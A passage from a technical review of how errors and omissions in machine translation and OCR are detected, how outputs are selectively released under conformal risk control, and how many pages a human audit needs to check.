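| CometKiwi-XXL | 64.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 54.3 | 65.9 |
| Coverage | 81.0 | 60.5 | 8.7 | 71.7 | 79.7 |

Both quality models lowered their average score by more than 25 points for partial omissions, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling partial errors a "systematic blind spot" of such models. The correlation for the coverage score also fell by eight points when partial omissions were included, so part of the problem is that half-complete translations are harder to rank than complete or useless ones.

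Individual scores can still be badly wrong. In one example, a German notice limits recycling to completely emptied containers ("nur restentleerte Gebinde"). CometKiwi gave 69.4 to "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", which drops both "only" and "completely", and 45.5 to "Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling", which keeps "only" but is clumsier English. CometKiwi also scored a Chinese translation that still contained the English word "evacuated" higher than a version entirely in Chinese, and xCOMET gave the translation with the English word 99.0.

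The coverage score detected omissions better than either quality model, probably because its prompt focuses on missing content rather than general quality. Anyone who needs complete translations should therefore measure completeness separately.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also list the errors in a translation and quote the words involved. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four such models with professional annotators on English–German and Chinese–English translations. The table shows how well the errors marked by each model matched those marked by the annotators, as F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors counted as matching if the marked text overlapped by at least one character, but omissions and additions also had to have the right label.

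| Error | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Professionals often disagreed with one another, so no judge could have scored close to 1. Three of the four models still scored far below the human level for omissions. They might have done better with more reasoning, which the researchers switched off for two of them and set to low for the third.

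The judges were also bad at counting characters, and at least 80% of the character positions they gave for errors did not match the words they had quoted. Almaghout and colleagues had to search for the quoted words instead, and a program that highlights errors for a reviewer should do the same.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* tested error detection on 225 test questions that DeepL had translated into nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 against professional annotations of all kinds of error, compared with 0.28 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.23 for Mistral-Large. But its recall was only 0.44, and its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language. Each language had a single annotator, so the study can't show whether a second professional would have agreed with the first more than GPT-5.2 did. *SiniticMTError* (2026) reports that language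 models had limited precision when marking errors in Sinitic languages.

Judges are even less reliable at confirming that a translation has no errors. In Almaghout and colleagues' data, two people reached an F1 of 0.10 on this question, and the best model reached 0.15. The passages were long, and in a text of several paragraphs one annotator nearly always finds some small fault that another accepts. WMT (2026) made detecting error-free segments a separate task in that year's evaluation.

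### Checking against several human translations

Classic texts often have several published translations, which show how much good translators differ. Metzger and colleagues used three English versions of the Pali Canon to decide which of their four models' translations to examine. They turned each translation into a vector and calculated its "drift". If $c$ is the vector of the model's translation, $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are those of the human translations and $\bar r$ is their average, then

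$$\text{drift} = \frac{\lVert c - \bar r \rVert}{\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \lVert r_k - \bar r \rVert}.$$

A drift of 1 means the model's translation is as far from the centre as the human translations typically are. A panel of three language models, given the Pali and all three human translations, then judged every translation with a drift above 1.5.

| Drift | Translations | Valid variation | Minor error | Major error |
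|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% |
| above 3 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% |

Extreme drift was therefore a good reason to check a translation, but unusual wording did not justify rejecting one. Omission or truncation was the largest category of major error, with 52 of 169 cases, but 48 of those came from Grok 4.3, so the count mostly reflects one model.

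Low drift didn't guarantee a good translation. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations with a drift below 1.5 and found three major errors. At that rate, the 5,597 translations below the threshold would contain about 84 major errors, half as many as the panel found above it. Because this estimate is based on only three errors, the true number could be from about 30 to 240.

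The panel was also tested against the same researcher's labels. It rated 10 of the 15 major errors as major and the other five as minor, so it passed none of them as valid. But it missed about half of all errors, mostly minor ones.

An aligner would probably have missed one major error. In the Pali, the daughters of Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, promise to tie up the Buddha and bring him under Māra's power. In the model's translation, they threaten to tie up Māra himself. The model changed "him" to "you", but nearly every word still has a counterpart in the Pali.

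### Detectors trained on artificial errors

Natural hallucinations are rare, so researchers often make their own. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, created 45,000 examples for Sinhala–English from 7,500 sentence pairs. They altered the English by changing a name or number, replacing a word with its opposite, swapping subject and object, or having a translation network rewrite the sentence with high randomness. They trained and tested a small network on a balanced set of 15,000 examples to label each English word as supported or not. Its word-level F1 was 0.841.

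A network trained this way could learn to recognise tampered English without reading the Sinhala. As a test, removing the Sinhala from the trained network's input lowered the AUC for whole sentences from 0.970 to 0.507, which is about chance. However, a version trained without the source still reached 0.850, so the alterations did leave traces in the English.

Their choice of threshold illustrates the averaging problem again. Flagging a sentence if any word looked unsupported gave an F1 of about 0.96 on their validation data. Requiring more than 20% of the words to look unsupported lowered the F1 to 0.57. When they fitted weights to the data to combine the detector with log-probability and LaBSE, log-probability received a weight of zero.

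These results are hard to apply to real translations. The detector flagged between 51 and 433 of 1,485 translations from eight NMT systems, but nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. It also can't detect omissions, because the training data has no labels for missing words. Dale and colleagues had already warned that comparisons of detectors on artificially provoked errors probably don't carry over to natural ones.

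The mix of examples matters too. Half of the test sentences contained errors, and 95% of the detector's flags were right. It also flagged 4.5% of the faithful sentences. If only 100 of 10,000 translations contained hallucinations and the detector caught 98 of them, it would raise another

$$0.045 \times 9{,}900 \approx 446$$

false alarms, so only 18% of its flags would be right. At HalloMTBench's rate of 3 in 10,000, it would raise about 450 false alarms to find three hallucinations.

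Larger sets of human labels should allow better training and testing of detectors. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated spans. With roughly 9,000 samples per pair, developers can train a detector on human judgments for each pair and keep separate data for testing.

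## Limiting the errors that reach users

Detectors miss some errors and raise many false alarms, so an archive or translation service has to decide which outputs to release and which to hold for a person to check. It may also want to promise that fewer than, say, 2% of released pages contain errors, but a good result on a test set is not enough to support that promise.

### Release rate and remaining errors

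Let $g_i$ be 1 if the system releases output $i$ and 0 if it withholds it, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the output is wrong. For $N$ outputs,

$$\text{release rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{error rate among released outputs} = \frac{\sum_i g_i e_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcribed pages contain an error, and the system withholds 150 pages, including 80 of those 100. It releases the other 850, a release rate of 85%, and 20 of them (2.4%) contain an error.

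For years, OCR developers have accepted rejecting some valid readings in order to remove more errors. *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR* (2018), whose tests included scanned dollar amounts, gives the example of a confidence threshold that rejects 10% of valid readings and removes 80% of the errors.

The 2.4% in the example was observed on checked pages. A statistical guarantee for unchecked pages must account for chance in the choice of test pages and specify how the new pages relate to them. Adjusting a threshold until the test pages meet the limit does neither. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, tuned a system that answers questions about photographs so that at most 10% of its released answers would be wrong. On new questions, the error rate was 10.9% to 14.3% across the five model set-ups.

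Some limits are out of reach without withholding a lot. If a share $\mu$ of all outputs is wrong and the limit for released outputs is $\alpha$, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them, however good its detector is. With 10% of pages wrong and a 2% limit, that is 8.2%.

### The Geometric Risk Controller

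*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* describes a release rule that needs no access to a model's internals. It relies on the idea that a reading with good support in the image should survive small changes to the image. For each cropped image of a word or short text, the Geometric Risk Controller works as follows:

1. It makes five views: the original and four copies that it has slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. The model reads each one with the same prompt and no random sampling.
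2. It evens out differences in spacing and, where appropriate, capitals. It then discards any reading that is too long for the amount of text visible in the image. At least three readings must remain.
3. It takes a vote. One reading must be the sole winner, with at least half of the remaining votes.
4. It measures how far the readings are from the winner, as edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The average must be no more than 0.4.
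5. If the winner passes every test, the controller releases it. Otherwise it withholds the image's text.

The table shows severe errors per thousand outputs on two sets of photographed text. An output counts as a severe error if its character error rate (CER) is at least 200%.

| Model and test set | Release rate | Severe errors, everything released | Severe errors, with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
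| LLaVA-Phi3, IIIT5K | 89.5% | 33.7 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, ICDAR 2013 | 89.0% | 35.6 | 3.7 |
| Gemma3, IIIT5K | 94.9% | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3, ICDAR 2013 | 93.0% | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| GLM-OCR, IIIT5K | 95.7% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| GLM-OCR, ICDAR 2013 | 96.2% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The paper's text gives some of these figures as percentages, which makes them look ten times too large. The correct unit is per thousand. IIIT5K has 3,000 images, so a rate of 33.7 per thousand matches the 101 severe errors that the paper mentions. With the controller, about one severe error remained.

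The paper also reports that a threshold on token probability removed far fewer severe errors at similar release rates, leaving 19.6 per thousand for LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K. This comparison is flawed, because for GLM-OCR on ICDAR 2013 the paper reports 5.8 severe errors per thousand with the threshold but only 1.8 before any selection. Withholding 4% of the same images could not raise the rate that much, so the two figures probably come from different subsets.

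The definition of a severe error matters more. The character error rate (CER) can reach 200% only if the output is at least twice as long as the correct text, so a 200% threshold counts only runaway output. It excludes a blank output, which has a CER of 100%, and a misread name such as "Kreuzner" for "Kretzner", which has a CER of 12.5%.

LLaVA-Phi3 read the text exactly right in 76.69% of the IIIT5K images that the controller released and 13.22% of those it withheld. By those figures, the model misread about 900 of the 3,000 images, of which the controller withheld about 270 and released about 630.

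Better selection could hardly have helped at this release rate, because LLaVA-Phi3 makes too many mistakes. Even if every withheld reading had been wrong, 21.8% of the released ones would have been wrong, compared with the actual 23.3%. By Kotte's formula, reducing the error rate among released readings to 2% would require withholding at least 28.5% of all readings.

### Errors that every view shares

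A misreading that is the same in all five views gets every vote, so the controller releases it. Errors from rewriting are likely to repeat across views. If a model reads the misprint "prbolem" as "problem" because of its language prior, shifting the image by a few pixels does not weaken that prior.

In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they had two VLMs extract values from invoices and advertising order forms five times each, with some randomness. In several tests, agreement between the runs was only a slightly better sign of a correct value than chance, because many errors were identical every time.

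The default settings also let some visible disagreements through. Suppose a model reads a date as "14 June" in three views and as "11 June" in two. The winner has 60% of the votes. Each dissenting reading differs in one of seven characters, so the average disagreement is

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{7}}{5} \approx 0.06,$$

far below 0.4, and the controller releases "14 June". The strictest setting requires at least 90% of the votes and would withhold the date. For LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, it lowered the release rate to 67.7%.

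The experiments cover only words and short passages. A whole page would rarely produce two identical readings, so the controller would have to work on lines or fields. Five views also take about 4.5 times as long as one, which may restrict the method to important items. The paper accurately calls its results "empirical" control, since the reductions were observed in experiments and are not guaranteed for other images.

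### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a way to turn checked examples into a guarantee. An archive would first have people transcribe $n$ calibration pages and define a loss, a number for how bad an output is, with a maximum of $B$. A withheld page has a loss of 0. The release rule has a strictness setting $\lambda$, which could be a threshold on any detector's score. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration pages, the method picks the least strict setting for which

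$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next page, so the expected loss on that page is at most $\alpha$.

With 1,000 calibration pages, losses between 0 and 1, and a 2% target, the average calibration loss must satisfy

$$\hat R_n(\lambda) \le \frac{1001 \times 0.02 - 1}{1000} = 1.902\%.$$

If each released page counts as either right or wrong, the archive can accept at most 19 wrong pages in the calibration set. With fewer than 49 calibration pages, the second term alone exceeds 2%, so the method withholds every page.

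The proof assumes that the calibration pages and the new page are exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. The loss must have a known maximum and never rise as the setting gets stricter. The strictest setting must also meet the target, which it does if it withholds everything.

The conformal prediction guarantee holds on average over both the new item and the choice of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An archive whose calibration set is unrepresentative by chance can therefore exceed the target error rate on every batch it processes.

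The method limits the share of all items that are both released and wrong, while most users would expect it to limit the share of released items that are wrong. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which applies the method to translating English into formal logic, counts a withheld item as 0 and a released error as 1, so its limit covers withheld items too. If a system releases half its pages and 2% of all pages are released errors, then 4% of the released pages are wrong.

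The method doesn't suit the error rate among released pages, because that rate can rise as the setting becomes stricter. If one of ten released pages is wrong and a stricter setting withholds two correct ones, the rate goes from 10% to 12.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure can fail almost completely for losses that behave like this. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that some control is still possible if the size $n$ of the calibration set is large compared with the number $m$ of settings tried, though the loss may exceed the target by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 settings and 1,000 pages, that expression is about 7 percentage points, too much for a 2% target.

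### What the loss should count

A guarantee covers only the errors that the loss counts. If the loss is the share of words in the output that are wrong, a model that skips 10 of a page's 30 lines and copies the rest perfectly has a loss of 0, and so does a model that returns a blank page. The archive could meet its target while losing a third of its text. The loss has to count missing lines as errors, unless the system withholds the page and flags it for attention.

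CER counts omissions, but it has no maximum, so an archive would have to cap it, for example at 100%. A false date or name also barely raises it. For police records, a better loss might be 1 if any name, date or number on the page is wrong, added or missing, and 0 otherwise. The archive would then have to withhold many more pages to reach the same target.

### Invoices and receipts

Jin and colleagues at the bank OCBC tested a related method on values that VLMs had extracted from page images. Their program combines three kinds of evidence: whether the value is legible and agrees with conventional OCR, whether it is in the usual place for that type of document, and whether it passes rules such as checksums and matches a second VLM's answer. It then searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate among released values within a limit, at a set confidence level.

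| Documents | Released at a 5% limit | Released at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| DocILE, real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% |
| FATURA, synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| VRDU, advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% |

When the threshold used only the VLMs' stated confidence in their answers, the release rate at the 10% limit was between 0.1% and 7.0%. The improvement is very large, but a bank could hardly accept one wrong value in ten without further checks. Errors are also counted per extracted value, so a skipped field doesn't seem to count as an error.

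*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) shows how much must be given up for a stronger guarantee. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 values from the OCR text of 800 receipts, and an automatic check counted 49.0% of them as correct. Gurram split the receipts into calibration and test halves 40 different ways, using a 10% limit each time.

| Promise | Released | Average error rate | Trials above 10% |
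|---|---|---|---|
| on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, values treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 90% confidence, corrected for values on the same receipt | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, whole receipts as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

A guarantee that holds on average was broken in almost half of the trials. Some of the drop in release rate after the first row occurs because that row uses a better confidence score than the others. The method in the last row limits the average error rate per receipt, and it allowed no releases in 19 of the 40 trials.

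The correction in the third row is necessary because errors cluster. If a receipt is blurred, many of its values will be wrong, so 1,000 values from 50 receipts contain less information than 1,000 values from 1,000 receipts. Gurram estimates that clustering roughly halved the effective size of the calibration set. Errors would probably also cluster among pages from the same volume or pages photographed in the same session.

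Another mistake is to train the confidence score and choose its threshold on the same data. In a smaller set of about 6,900 values, this released 41.6% of the values, but 12.7% of those released were wrong and 95% of the trials exceeded the limit. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2% and the release rate to 26.6%.

Three people then rechecked 149 released values and found two wrong (1.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%). Gurram attributes the low figure to false alarms, which are correct values that the automatic check had marked as wrong. Across the receipt data, 21% of the supposed errors were false alarms. That share would lower an error rate of 9.7% only to 7.7%, so if false alarms are the whole explanation, they must have been more common among the released values. Gurram scores omissions separately, so the limits don't cover them.

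### New collections and languages

Exchangeability fails when the new pages differ from the calibration pages. An archive that calibrates on clean typescript and then processes scratched microfilm has no guarantee for the microfilm, even if it uses the same model and threshold. It also loses the guarantee if it uses a hosted model and the provider updates that model. Kotte tested language models on tasks such as finding names in text and answering questions. Of the 16 thresholds applied to a new dataset on which the model's overall error rate was above the target, 14 missed the target.

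Calibration that works on average across a dataset can fail for individual languages. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, used a conformal method to put an interval around the automatic quality score of each translation. The intervals were meant to contain the human score 90% of the time, and on average they did. But with some methods of estimating uncertainty, the figure was as low as 79% for Pashto–English and Tamil–English. Calibrating each language pair separately brought every pair to between 88% and 92%.

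Separate calibration did not fix a more serious problem, the unreliability of the intervals for the worst translations. Fewer than half of the original intervals for these translations contained the human score. Grouping translations by predicted quality raised that share, but it remained far below 90%, probably because the program had to estimate which translations were bad. A guarantee that holds on average can therefore fail for the outputs that most need checking.

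These intervals are also of limited use for deciding which translations to release, because the scoring model needs a human reference translation. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) also produced intervals for translation quality, in six language pairs, and confirmed that the method needs exchangeable data to work well. Neither study limits how often translations contain invented content or omit something.

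*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that are not exchangeable. For most archives, it would be simpler to draw a new random sample from each collection and language and calibrate again.

### How many pages to audit

An audit can set a limit without any theory about detectors. People check a random sample of the released pages against the originals and count the pages with errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ pages is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

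$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 pages without an error, the limit is 0.99%.

| Upper limit on the error rate | Pages to check, all without errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pages contain an error requires checking about 30,000 pages and finding no errors. At five minutes a page, that would take 2,500 hours. Showing that a translation system invents content in fewer than 3 of 10,000 sentences, roughly the rate in HalloMTBench, would require checking about 10,000 sentences and finding no invented content.

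The same arithmetic applies to the Geometric Risk Controller's zero in the table. With Gemma3, the controller released about 2,850 IIIT5K images without a severe error. Even if those images were a random sample of everything the system would read, the true rate of severe errors could be as high as 1 per thousand.

A single wrong page in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. An archive can't keep adding pages until the result looks good, because the formula assumes a sample size chosen in advance. An archive is also unlikely to pass an audit if its true error rate is only just below the limit. Even at a true rate of 0.2%, a sample of 300 pages would be free of errors only 55% of the time.

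A sample used to estimate the error rate has to be random, which conflicts with checking the riskiest pages first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks translations by risk so that reviewers with limited time can correct as many errors as possible, but the error rate among the riskiest translations is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a project that used both approaches. Native speakers reviewed every translation that failed an automatic check and a random 20% of those that passed. The random sample shows how often the check lets errors through.

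Automatic scores can reduce the human work needed to compare two translation systems. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) have people rate a small sample and use those ratings to correct the bias in automatic scores for the remaining sentences. The fraction of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the ratings. The saving would probably be small for rare cases of invented text, which quality scores often miss.

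### Whether reviewers notice fluent errors

All these calculations assume that the auditors find every error on the pages they check. If they notice only half of the wrong pages, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 2%, not 1%.

Some evidence suggests that people react less to errors in fluent text. In a pilot survey, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) found that awkward language affected users' reactions to machine translation more than wrong meaning did. The study was small, and it measured trust rather than how many errors people caught.

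In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked physicians to decide whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. Some had help from quality estimation, which improved their judgement of when to rely on a translation. Others saw a back-translation, meaning the output translated back into English. This helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which quality estimation missed. The reason may be that a back-translation shows physicians what the translated text says, while a quality score shows only that something may be wrong. However, translating the text back can introduce new errors or hide existing ones.

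Highlighting suspicious words for reviewers may help less than hoped. *QE4PE* (2025) had people correct machine translations with and without highlights on likely errors. Their corrections generally improved the text, but the highlights made no clear difference to the quality of individual segments. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), human corrections to specialised texts raised an automatic quality score by only 0.7 points for translators and 0.8 for subject experts. The corrections may still have been useful, because changing a wrong "Monday" to "Friday" may hardly affect such a score.

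These studies are all about translation, so they don't show how often someone checking a transcription against its page would miss "Kreuzner". Human transcribers also make errors. *Unlocking the Archives* (2024) notes that professional transcription services guarantee only 99% accuracy, or one wrong word in 100, and only if the handwriting and image are clear.

The law requires human review for some uses. In the United States, a 2024 federal regulation on access to health care (45 CFR 92.201) required a qualified human translator to review machine translations when the text was critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy was essential, or when the source was complex or technical. For scholarly work, Metzger and colleagues recommend using language models for first drafts. They say the checks on their Pali translations do not justify publishing them without human judgement.
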